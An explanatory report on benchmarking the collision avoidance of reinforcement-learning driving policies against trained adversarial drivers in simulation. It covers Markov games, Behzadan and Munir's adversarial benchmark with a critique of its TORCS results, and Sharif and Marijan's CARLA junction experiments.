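# Testing collision avoidance in self-driving cars against adversarial road users

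## What does it mean to test a driving policy against other road users?

Collision avoidance is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses speed and steering to keep clear of other traffic. Engineers long wrote this software as explicit rules or control equations. Many research groups now produce it by reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in a simulator, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself over many attempts to score higher. A car trained this way may go a long time in simulated traffic without an accident, but how strong that evidence of safety is depends on how the other traffic behaves. Since at least 2018, researchers have therefore also trained a second driving program, in the same simulator, to make the first one crash.

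In this report, the tested car is the vehicle under evaluation. Papers also call it the ego vehicle, the victim or the system under test. The adversary is the driver that researchers train or choose to make the tested car fail.

### One car at a junction

A simulated car waiting to turn onto a busier road receives an observation several times a second, such as its own speed and the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps each observation to an action such as braking or pulling out, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The simulator then advances everything by one step and issues a reward. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, compared six training algorithms in a simulated city. In their reward, the car loses 50 points for a collision and half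 a point for leaving the road, and earns ten times the sum of its speed and its progress towards the goal.

Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. To illustrate its effect, suppose that pulling out at once, instead of waiting for a gap, earns the car 5 extra points of progress but sometimes leads to a crash ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the 50-point penalty counts for 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 17.4 points, when the car chooses. Ignoring the progress lost after a crash, pulling out has the higher expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below about 29%. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for about 45 points and the threshold drops to 11%.

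The chance of a crash in this sum depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. If drivers on the main road nearly always brake for a car that pulls out, the chance is close to zero, and a policy of pulling out is correct under the designers' reward. That policy has learned to rely on those particular drivers braking, but its training score could reflect either this reliance or skill at junctions.

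### A second driver

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this model has only one decision-maker, so any other agent can only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed a more general model, the Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them do. At the junction, whether the two cars touch depends on the tested car's action a and the other driver's action b, so the transition rule becomes T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of reaching state s′ from state s given both actions.

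With two drivers, it is no longer obvious what a good policy is. In many Markov games, no policy does best against every opponent, because the result depends on who the opponent is. Game theorists therefore judge each policy by how it performs against the opponent against which it does worst, and a tester who adopts that standard has to find that opponent.

Freezing the tested car's policy makes the search manageable. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the frozen policy chooses action a in state s. From the adversary's seat, the probability of the next state is then

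P(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The sum runs over every action the tested car might take, so the left-hand side no longer depends on that action. It is a fixed transition rule that depends only on the state and the adversary's own action, as in a Markov decision process. If the tested car's policy uses a memory of earlier observations, that memory counts as part of the state. The frozen driver is now part of the adversary's environment, like the friction of the road. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore search for the adversary's best response, which is the policy that gives the adversary the most reward against this fixed driver.

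Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to attack simulated robots. They justify assuming a frozen policy by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Their adversary only needs to play against the policy and observe its actions, without seeing inside the network. Because the adversary does not know P, it must learn by trial and error. It only approximates the best response, without formal guarantees, so if it finds no crash, the car may be safe or the search may have been weak.

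In his own experiment, Littman trained four policies for a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and two with his variant, minimax-Q, which assumes the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the learner. He then froze each policy and trained a "challenger" against it.

| Policy | Won against random play | Won against a hand-written player | Won against its own challenger |
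|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |

The four policies were indistinguishable against random play. The second did best against the hand-written player, which Littman attributed to luck, but it won no games against its challenger. The zeros are partly due to the game itself. Q-learning produces policies that always do the same thing in the same position, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. No matching theorem exists for roads. Car testers should worry that results against random play did not predict results against the challengers.

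Soccer is also a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving is not, since two drivers at a junction both want to get across without a crash. This difference matters first when choosing how to reward an adversary. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) object to adversaries that minimise the tested car's return. That return also includes efficiency and comfort, so such an adversary may just make the ride slow and jerky. They reward their own adversary only for collisions.

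A crash caused by an adversary does not by itself show that the tested car drove badly. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in a collaborative game like driving "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". Drivers can hardly use a road without trusting others to stay in their lanes, and an adversary can exploit that trust.

### False readings and real manoeuvres

Robustness has two different meanings in this literature. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) distinguish changes to what an agent observes from changes to the environment's dynamics.

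Fan and colleagues test a driving policy by altering its observations. The policy receives the car's own speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and velocity of six surrounding vehicles. An adversary slightly changes these numbers before they reach the policy, without moving the vehicles themselves. A false reading does harm only if it changes the car's action. Faulty sensors and stickers that make a camera misread a road sign also produce false observations.

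An alteration of the dynamics directly changes the next state, and so every later one. Some researchers do this by pushing a simulated robot with extra forces; *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such adversaries under attacks on the dynamics. A human or simulated driver who cuts in, brakes hard or edges over the line also alters the dynamics. The formula above also works in the other direction. If the adversary is held fixed, the tested car faces a Markov decision process whose transition rule differs from the one it trained in. Collision-avoidance tests against other road users are about this second sort of robustness. The adversary controls a vehicle's steering and pedals, and whatever it does has to be physically possible and, in the stricter versions, legal. Gleave and colleagues note that other drivers can affect the camera image only in a physically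 realistic way and cannot "make a building disappear".

The two overlap in practice, because a manoeuvre also changes what the other car sees. Gleave and colleagues showed this with humanoid robots in a game where a runner has to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%, even though it never stood up and only lay on the ground in contorted positions. When the researchers hid the adversarial blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. The adversary had been winning by changing what the runner observed, which it could do only by moving its body. The effect may well be weaker on the road, because a car in a lane can take up far fewer odd postures than a robot with dozens of joints. Still, a car in a driving test can crash because it had no room left or because an unfamiliar sight confused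 its network, and the collision count doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Traffic that reacts and traffic that does not

An adversarial road user can test a driving policy only if the simulation lets the two cars affect each other, and many driving tests do not. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path for each moment of a recorded drive, and the tester measures how close that path is to the one the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a path may look reasonable beside the recording but turn out differently once the car follows it, sees a new scene and plans again.

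In a closed-loop test, the tested car's actions change what happens next, but the other vehicles don't necessarily react to it. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark built on recorded driving, has one closed-loop task in which the surrounding vehicles react and another in which they follow their recorded paths regardless. The second arrangement is called log replay. If the tested car brakes a little earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind it keeps to its old path and can run into it. According to *NuPlan*, which cites earlier work, the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation come from traffic that does not react.

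Some researchers still defend log replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, on the grounds that a reactive traffic model would mix its own errors into the tested car's score. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replay because it is repeatable and its paths are real, but acknowledges that the other vehicles do not react to the tested car.

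The worry about traffic models is fair, because a car's collision rate depends on the traffic it is tested in. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the same driving program for eight seconds at a time in several kinds of traffic. It collided in 1.53% of cases under log replay and in 1.45% among vehicles run by a model learned from data. The rate was 2.33% among vehicles run by the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and its gap to the vehicle in front. The researchers attribute this higher rate to the fact that the formula responds only to the vehicle ahead. In traffic from another learned model, which did not update as the scene unfolded, the rate was 8.92%. Even so, log replay cannot be used to test a car against an adversary, because a recorded vehicle cannot respond to the car's weaknesses.

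### Why ordinary traffic seldom finds the crash

Dangerous situations differ from one driving policy to the next, so simulating reactive traffic or scripting hard cases by hand may not reach them. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) proposes training an adversary because random or scripted obstacles are prone to miss the states that are critical for the particular mechanism under test. A script covers only the cases its author thought of, and random driving may take too long to find the rest. Suppose a car crashes only if the driver beside it makes the right choice among five actions ten times in a row. Random driving produces that sequence about once in ten million attempts. A learning adversary can find it much sooner if its reward rises along the way, for example as the gap between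 the cars closes.

Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. In the blocking game, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, while the trained adversary won 86%, so strange behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner. But in a penalty shoot-out, the same two opponents won between 30% and 50% of games. Random opponents need no training, and some policies are weak enough to lose to them, so it makes sense to try them first.

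### When the crash is already certain

An unconstrained adversary can also win trivially, by putting the tested car in a situation where it cannot avoid a collision. In robotics, this is called an inevitable collision state, which Fraichard and Asama define in *Inevitable collision states* as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the system follows. The definition accounts for how the vehicle can move and for both fixed and moving obstacles.

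*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall. It has not hit the wall yet, but no action can prevent the collision. For a vehicle that can only brake, a collision is inevitable once the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed. At 7.6 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that Fan and colleagues allow their simulated car, the stopping distance is about 13 metres at 50 km/h and about 51 metres at 100 km/h. Real cars can also swerve, which makes the region of inevitable collision smaller and its shape much harder to work out. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine exactly whether a given state lies inside the region.

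A collision may have become inevitable seconds before impact, so any mistake was made earlier, before the car entered an inevitable collision state. Sometimes the avoidance system itself steers the car into such a state. According to research cited by Behzadan and Munir, the collision-avoidance system of commercial aircraft may do this in crowded airspace, even though it had met the US aviation regulator's requirements.

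Unlike with a wall, whether a crash with another vehicle is inevitable depends on what that vehicle does next. If the tester knows the other car's path, they can in principle check every manoeuvre of the tested car against it. If the other car is an adversary that can respond to each manoeuvre, a crash is inevitable from many more states, because the other car can also swerve to block an escape that would have cleared its known path. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found a related problem with robots in crowds. So many states counted as inevitable collisions that a robot avoiding all of them would have had to stop and wait far too often. They instead estimated the probability of collision, allowing for people and robots who may react to the robot as it moves. A tester who wants to blame a crash on the policy must likewise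 decide what to assume about the other driver before asking whether a better policy could have avoided the crash from the same starting situation.

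## How does a trained adversary turn collision avoidance into a benchmark?

When an adversary makes a car crash, the tester learns that the crash is possible. To compare two collision-avoidance systems, the tester also needs numbers obtained in the same way for both. Behzadan and Munir proposed a procedure for this in a 2018 preprint and revised it for a journal in 2019. The tester trains a new adversary of the same design against each system, then compares how long each adversary took to learn and how much harm it did. The procedure consists of a simulator, an objective for the adversary, a learning algorithm and a set of metrics.

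### The simulator and the adversary's objective

Any simulator will work if outside software can read its state, control its vehicles and set the pace of simulated time. The pace matters because learning takes computing time. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes a competition version of TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, that waits 10 milliseconds for a driver's next action and repeats the last one if none arrives. An adversary still updating its network after 10 milliseconds would therefore keep driving on old commands, and the benchmark would partly measure the computer's speed.

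The tester then chooses the adversary's goal. Behzadan and Munir give three options, each with an example reward. Below, T is the tested car, A is the adversary, and d is any measure of distance.

For a direct collision between the two cars, the adversary's reward at time t is

R = η · C′ − d(T, A).

Here η is 1 if the cars have collided and 0 if not, and C′ is the value of a collision to the adversary. The distance term adds a small reward for every metre the adversary gains on the tested car, which guides it towards its first crash. The choice of d can mislead the adversary, though. The opponent sensors in the TORCS competition measure distance "as the crow flies", even across the edges of the track. With d measured this way, an adversary on the far side of a hairpin bend may get almost as much reward as one right behind the tested car.

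For an induced collision, the adversary should make the tested car hit something else, such as a barrier or a third vehicle:

R = η_T · C_T − d(T, A) − η_A · C_A.

η_T and η_A record whether the tested car and the adversary have each collided with another object. C_T is what the adversary gains when the tested car crashes, and C_A is what it loses when it crashes itself. If a crash between the two cars counts for both, ramming earns C_T − C_A. Ramming therefore still pays whenever C_A is smaller than C_T, and the adversary has little reason to learn the harder trick. Behzadan and Munir require only that both values be positive, so a tester who wants crashes with third objects should set C_A above C_T.

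The last option, trajectory manipulation, needs no crash:

R = −d(T, A) − d(T, S′(t)).

S′(t) is where the tested car would be at time t if it followed the path the adversary wants. The reward is highest, at zero, when the tested car is exactly there and the adversary is right beside it. An adversary could learn from this reward to push a car towards a different motorway exit. A car that always moves away from a threatened collision lets whoever makes the threat choose its direction, and Behzadan and Munir cite researchers who steered drones this way.

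### How the adversary learns

Steering, throttle and brake can take any value within a range, but many reinforcement-learning algorithms choose from a short list of actions. A tester could limit each control to a few settings, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controls. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. The paper introduces DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that outputs a value within the range for each control, and Behzadan and Munir use it to train their adversary.

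DDPG uses two networks. The actor, μ, maps what the adversary observes to an action. The critic, Q, estimates the discounted return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. After every step, the adversary stores the state s, its action b, the reward r and the next state s′ in a memory, which in Behzadan and Munir's version holds a million steps. It then draws 64 stored steps at random and computes a target for each:

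y = r + γ · Q′(s′, μ′(s′)).

The target y is the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state. The algorithm adjusts the critic to move Q(s, b) towards y, then adjusts the actor so that its actions get higher values from the critic. Q′ and μ′ are lagging copies of the critic and actor. They move only 0.1% of the way towards the current versions at each update, because training the critic towards its own latest estimates tends to make it unstable.

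The adversary adds random noise to its actions to find others that might work. The noise at each step is similar to the noise at the previous step, so its car holds a swerve for a moment instead of just jittering, as it would with independent noise.

### What counts as a score

Behzadan and Munir propose three kinds of metrics. One is the number of training episodes before the adversary converges, meaning that it stops improving. If the adversary quickly finds a way to endanger a system, they take this as a sign of weak "resilience".

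Other metrics from testing the trained adversary include the time or distance before it causes damage and the amount of damage to each car. A short time indicates weak "robustness", and damage to the tested car means a higher risk. The researchers treat damage to the adversary as a sign of lower risk, because it makes a deliberate attack more expensive.

The remaining metrics describe the starting conditions, such as the number and placement of vehicles on the road. A tester could add vehicles until the avoidance system fails and report the largest number it can safely share the road with.

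The paper does not distinguish resilience from robustness. It treats a long time to collision as a sign of robustness when describing the metrics, but as a sign of resilience in the case study. The first author later defined the terms separately in Behzadan and Hsu (2019), *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*. There, resilience is the smallest number of disturbances needed to cause the greatest possible harm, and robustness is the greatest harm that a fixed number of disturbances can cause.

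They tried these definitions on three learned controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart, with an adversary that could force a controller to take its worst action. The controllers nearly tied on resilience. By the end of training, the adversaries needed between 7.1 and 7.7 forced actions on average to ruin an episode. But when the adversary could force only five actions, the loss ranged from 224 to 462.5 points out of a possible 500, so the two definitions measure different things. Neither applies directly to Behzadan and Munir's driving test, where the adversary drives as it likes, with no limit on the number of disturbances.

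### Two drivers on a racetrack

For their case study, Behzadan and Munir compared two drivers in TORCS. One was Olethros, which comes with the simulator and uses model-predictive control. This type of controller uses a model of how the car moves to predict where different sequences of steering and braking would take it, carries out the start of the best sequence, and then plans again. The other driver had learned to drive by DDPG, with the network design of Lillicrap and colleagues. Behzadan and Munir report in their preprint that the only notable change was that this driver also received its distances to the other cars, which it needed to avoid them. They do not state what reward they used to train this driver or how much traffic it met while learning.

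Each test had five cars on a track called Street 1: the tested car, the adversary and three standard TORCS drivers. The adversary's objective was direct collision with C′ = 200, so it received a reward of 200 for a step in collision, minus its distance from the tested car. It also learned by DDPG, with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Mean over 100 runs | Model-predictive driver | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|
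| Training episodes until the adversary converged | 470 | 890 |
| Adversary's return | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Time to first collision | 22.44 s | 51.31 s |
| Damage | 44.7% | 46.4% |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver is "more resilient but less robust". They call it more resilient because the adversary needed nearly twice as many episodes to learn, and then took more than twice as long to hit it. They judge it less robust based only on the adversary's return, which ended up 11% higher. Under the paper's own account of the metrics, however, the longer time to collision would make the learned driver the more robust of the two.

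The damage figures do not break the tie. The table does not specify whose damage it counts, and in the framework, damage to the tested car and damage to the adversary have opposite meanings. The unit is also unclear, because the TORCS competition interface counts damage in points and the paper does not define 100% damage.

### What the return measures

The adversary earns 200 for a crash, yet its return is 13,900. If the episode ended at the first collision, the return could never exceed 200, so the episodes must have continued after it.

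How long they went on depends on whether the reported returns are discounted, which is unclear from the paper. A step can earn at most 200, so if the returns are plain sums, 13,900 requires at least 70 steps in collision and 15,400 requires at least 77. The actual counts must then be higher, because the adversary also loses reward for its distance from the tested car at every step before contact. On this reading, return mostly measures how long the adversary kept hitting or pushing the tested car.

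Behzadan and Munir do not give their step length, so it is unclear how many seconds 70 steps last. One step of the TORCS competition software lasts about 20 milliseconds, according to Loiacono and colleagues, which would make 70 steps about 1.4 seconds. But *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Learning based Lateral Control for Autonomous Driving* (2018) gives a fixed rate of five control steps per second for the same software, which would make 70 steps 14 seconds.

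Now suppose that the returns are discounted at 0.99 from the start of the episode. Even unbroken contact from the first step onwards would then be worth at most

200 + 200 × 0.99 + 200 × 0.99² + … = 200 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,000.

If contact begins only after k steps, the maximum discounted return drops to 20,000 × 0.99ᵏ. To reach 13,900, the adversary would have to hit the model-predictive driver within about 36 steps, or 7.2 seconds even at the slower rate, but the reported mean is 22.44 seconds. For the learned driver, the limit is 26 steps, or 5.2 seconds, compared with a reported 51.31 seconds. Undiscounted sums fit the table much better, unless the returns come from training episodes with far earlier crashes than the test drives had.

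The definition of η also leaves open whether η stays at 1 for the rest of an episode after a crash. If it does, the return counts the time since the first crash, whether or not the cars are still touching.

On any of these readings, the return and the time to first collision can disagree. An adversary that follows the tested car at ten metres loses 10 points per step, and a single step of contact offsets twenty steps of following. The adversary can therefore approach slowly and still get a high return if it makes more contact afterwards. The learned driver may have been hard to reach but easy to push around once reached. That could matter on a racetrack, but most people would want to know about the first crash when the car is meant for the road.

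The adversary also wasn't trained to crash as soon as possible. Discounting favors earlier crashes, but only weakly when the collision is far off. With 20-millisecond steps, a collision at 22.44 seconds is 1,122 steps from the start of the episode, where the 200-point collision reward is worth only 200 × 0.99¹¹²², or about 0.0025 points. For most of the drive, such an adversary would respond almost entirely to the distance term. An adversary rewarded for early crashes might well have produced shorter times against both drivers.

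### Are the differences real?

The table gives means without any measure of spread, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. As a rough test, if the 100 runs are independent and equally variable for both drivers, a gap between two means exceeds two standard errors when it is larger than about 0.28 standard deviations. Chance could explain the 28.9-second gap in time to collision only if the times had a standard deviation above 100 seconds, about twice the longer mean, which seems unlikely. A standard deviation of 6 percentage points would be enough to put the 1.7-point gap in damage in doubt, and one of about 5,300 would do the same for the gap in returns.

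This arithmetic assumes that each run used a separately trained adversary. The average number of training episodes suggests this, but the paper does not describe the runs. If the researchers trained one adversary per driver and ran it 100 times, the means don't measure how much luck in training affected the results, and with DDPG that effect can be large. When Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG to drive in TORCS, some copies learned to complete a lap while others with the same settings "failed to learn a sensible policy". *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports high variance between DDPG trials, and that TORCS can produce different results even from the same random seed. Two equally good drivers could therefore differ twofold in time to collision because one adversary happened to learn better than the other.

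The gap in time, even if real, may not reflect a difference in collision avoidance. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) notes that in the sample recordings Behzadan and Munir published, the adversary approaches its target from behind at high speed. A car can do little about that, and on a public road the adversary would be at fault. The time to first collision also includes the time the adversary takes to catch up, so a faster car lasts longer even if it is no better at avoiding others. Behzadan and Munir report no speeds for either driver.

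A car can also get a good collision score by barely moving. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) found that two of their seven trained cars had no collisions because they stood still for most of the test. They therefore report each car's speed alongside its collisions, which other tests could easily do too.

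Behzadan and Munir also do not report how long either driver lasted with an ordinary fifth car in the adversary's place. TORCS is a racing simulator, and its standard drivers may occasionally collide even without an adversary. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the harm the adversary's training caused.

The study tests only two drivers, so it cannot support a general claim about learned and model-predictive control. The drivers differ in their inputs, their training and probably their speed, and any of these differences could explain the result. Behzadan and Munir limit their conclusion to these two systems in this environment. They offer the case study as a demonstration of the framework, and it does show that the procedure runs and gives different numbers for different drivers.

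### An optimal adversary?

Behzadan and Munir describe their benchmark as the worst case of meeting "an optimal adversarial agent". That description is too strong. Their preprint also claimed that the framework is "guaranteed to converge if the objective is reachable", but the journal version does not include that sentence. Lillicrap and colleagues had already written that when the algorithm uses neural networks, "convergence is no longer guaranteed". Behzadan and Hsu later conceded that training their own adversaries might not reach the global optimum, and called the resulting score a loose lower bound.

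What an imperfect adversary does establish can be written in one line. Let J(α, π) be the average harm that an adversary α does to a frozen driving policy π, and let α̂ be the adversary that training happened to produce. Then

J(α̂, π) ≤ max over α of J(α, π).

The right-hand side is the true worst case. The left-hand side is the score the benchmark reports, which can only be equal or lower. For time to collision, the inequality reverses, so the reported time can only be equal to or longer than the worst case. A mean of 51.31 seconds shows that some adversary can hit the learned driver that soon on average, but a better one might need only ten seconds. A high harm score is therefore informative by itself, while a low one may only reflect a weak adversary. Comparing two drivers is harder because the reported score may be close to the worst case for one and far below it for the other, so the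 ranking could be wrong even without sampling error.

Nobody knows how large this shortfall is on the road, but researchers can calculate it in some card games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained attackers against very simple players of two-player Texas hold'em poker, whose exact worst-case losses they could calculate. The table gives losses in big blinds per game. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

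| Simple player | True worst case | Learned attacker | Hand-designed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned attacker found only 69% of the weakness of the player who always calls. Its results make that player look barely worse than the one who always folds, although the true gap is large. The hand-designed attacker did nearly perfectly against the player who always calls, because it happens to assume that opponents always call. Against random play, it missed a third of the possible winnings.

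An attack can also fail against a target with plenty of weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a chess program at different points in the program's training. It learned to beat an early version but not the later ones, even though the program was still weak by chess-engine standards. They attribute this to the attacker never winning a game against the later versions, which left it nothing to learn from. The distance term in the driving reward partly protects against this because it rewards the adversary before any crash, but the adversary may still learn only to tailgate.

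Timbers and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an attack can be informative. A chess player who loses only to one very clever line and a player who always resigns have the same worst case, but an attacker needs far more training to learn to beat the first. When they gave a Go program more time to search for its moves, their attacker took longer to find a winning trick. This supports Behzadan and Munir's decision to count training episodes. However, the count depends on the attacker's algorithm and learning rate, and it needs a stated rule for when training has converged, which Behzadan and Munir's paper does not give. An adversary can also converge on a way of driving that seldom causes a crash.

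### The same car against different attackers

Results in driving experiments also depend on the attacker. Sharif and Marijan used five different learning algorithms to train five adversaries against the same car at a four-way junction, keeping the car's driving policy fixed. They then tested each adversary at that junction and at a T-junction where none had trained. Scores range from 0, for no collisions between the tested car and other vehicles, to 1.

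| Adversary's algorithm | Four-way junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.35 | 0 |
| A3C | 0.06 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 0 | 0.15 |
| A2C | 0 | 0 |
| DQN | 0 | 0 |

A tester who had tried only A2C or DQN would have reported no vehicle collisions at either junction, and one who had tried only PPO would have found the T-junction safe. A second tested car faced two other adversaries. One of them, trained by DDPG, the algorithm that Behzadan and Munir used, scored 0 at the junction where it had trained but 0.57 at the one it had never seen. An adversary's strength evidently varies with the junction as well as the algorithm. These figures come from 50 test episodes per setting, with no measure of spread, so the small ones deserve little weight.

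The limits a tester places on the adversary also affect the score. Kuutti and colleagues had an adversary drive in front of a car that had learned to follow at a safe distance, and varied the adversary's speed range. The adversary caused no crashes in five training runs of 2,500 episodes each when it could drive at 17 to 30 metres per second, but an average of two per run when the range was widened to 12 to 35.

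The number of episodes also matters. Between 17 and 35 metres per second, the first crash came on average at episode 2,451 of 2,500. If the researchers had stopped a tenth earlier, they would have recorded no crashes in that range.

Their results are also direct evidence that the adversaries were not optimal. Against another car, which had learned to follow by imitation, adversaries limited to speeds between 12 and 30 metres per second caused about 800 crashes per training run. When the researchers raised the upper limit to 35, the number fell to 644. With a lower limit of 17, the same change cut crashes from 487 to 315. The wider range includes every speed in the narrower one, so an optimal adversary would never do worse with it. These adversaries did, presumably because they had more options to search in the same number of episodes. Timbers and colleagues saw the same effect in poker, where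 the hand-designed attacker sometimes won more when it had fewer kinds of bet to choose from.

Different learning models can give different results, so Behzadan and Munir ask testers to use the same one throughout a comparison. This keeps a tester from accidentally giving one driver an easier opponent, but a particular attacker may still suit one driver better than another, as the hand-designed poker attacker suited the player who always calls. A tester can reduce this risk by training several kinds of adversary against each driver, repeating each training run, and keeping the worst result. Every extra run tightens the bound but requires more computing. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day in their larger board-game experiments, and they did not tune the attacker's settings because of the computing required.

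## What happens when learned drivers meet a learned adversary?

Behzadan and Munir's learned driver raced on a track and received its exact distances to the other cars. A city car may have only camera images to go by, and other drivers cross its path. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, tested learned drivers under these conditions in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban streets. Their method, MAD-ARL (Multi-Agent Driving with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains an adversary to make two drivers fail, then resumes training the drivers with that adversary on the road. The study is small and now old, but it covers both the attack and the attempted repair.

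### Three cars at a T-junction

Each driver receives an 84-by-84-pixel image from a camera on the front of its car and picks one of nine settings of steering, throttle and brake. Sharif and Marijan trained all the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy.

All the driving takes place at one T-junction. One tested car follows the main road, and the adversary turns left out of the side road across that car's lane. According to the paper, the other tested car also drives straight on, but the coordinates given for it end in the side road, about 5.5 metres from where the adversary starts.

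The two drivers first trained together for 610 episodes, with no third car present. Sharif and Marijan then froze both policies and trained the adversary for 101 episodes against one of them. They tested both drivers with the adversary for 50 episodes, unfroze them, retrained them in its presence for 306 episodes, and tested them again. They went through all this twice, with two different rewards for the adversary:

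R_collision = (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + Fₜ/10 + 5(CVₜ + COₜ) + 0.05(IOₜ + IOLₜ)

R_offroad = (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + Fₜ/10 + 0.05(IOₜ + IOLₜ)

F is the car's speed. The paper defines D as the distance covered, but the D term rewards progress only if D is the distance left to the destination. CV is 1 when the car collides with a vehicle, and CO is 1 when it collides with another object. IO is 1 when the car leaves the road at the junction, and IOL is 1 when it strays from its lane. All four are otherwise 0.

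The off-road reward has no term for the tested cars, so an adversary trained on it neither gains nor loses from a crash. The off-road terms together add at most 0.1 per step, which the adversary can also earn by driving one unit of speed faster. The formula therefore mostly rewards speed, regardless of what the adversary hits or where it drives. It is an adversary only in the sense that the researchers used it to make the tested cars fail.

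| | Car collisions, driver 1 | Car collisions, driver 2 | First collision, driver 1 | First collision, driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Collision-seeking adversary | 0.19 | 0.10 | 59.7 s | 28.0 s |
| Off-road adversary | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13.8 s | 14.5 s |
| Collision-seeking adversary, after retraining | 0.26 | 0.39 | 92.1 s | 113.5 s |
| Off-road adversary, after retraining | 0.08 | 0.07 | 15.2 s | 14.2 s |

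Each collision figure is the fraction of an episode that counted as an error, averaged over 50 episodes. Sharif and Marijan do not explain the calculation, but the fraction seems to be a share of simulation steps. If so, a car that hits another early in an episode and stays stuck against it could score close to 1 for that episode with a single crash, and a rate of 0.55 would not mean that the car crashed in 55% of episodes.

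The drivers were not very good even without an adversary. The second driver had an off-road error rate of 0.28, and both sometimes ran into the footpath. Sharif and Marijan attribute these errors to testing the cars for longer than they had explored in training. A test episode lasts 2,000 steps, while the training totals imply an average of about 490 steps per episode. The tested routes are only about 27 and 44 metres long in a straight line, so many of the recorded errors may have happened after a competent driver would have left the junction.

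### Why the reckless driver did more harm

The adversary with no reward for crashing caused more crashes, and caused them sooner, than the one that sought collisions. Sharif and Marijan's explanation is that the collision-seeking adversary targets the tested cars, whereas the other crosses the junction partly off the road, which neither driver has seen anyone do. The resulting camera images are natural, but the networks respond to them with bad decisions. The tested cars then hit each other as well as the adversary. With the off-road adversary present, the tested cars' own off-road error rates rose from 0.09 and 0.28 to 0.91 and 0.97. If this account is right, the adversary wins in the same way as Gleave and colleagues' robot on the ground.

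The explanation is plausible, but Sharif and Marijan did not test it. They could have done so by, for example, hiding the adversary from the drivers' cameras. More ordinary explanations are also possible.

The gap between 0.19 and 0.55 may partly reflect when episodes end. Sharif and Marijan mention that runs with the collision-seeking adversary stopped early after a collision, which left less time for the tested cars to hit roadside objects. If those runs ended at the first crash, stopping early would also lower the rate of car collisions, because a car could not then spend half an episode in contact with another. Early stopping does not affect the times to first collision, which also show that the off-road adversary takes effect much earlier.

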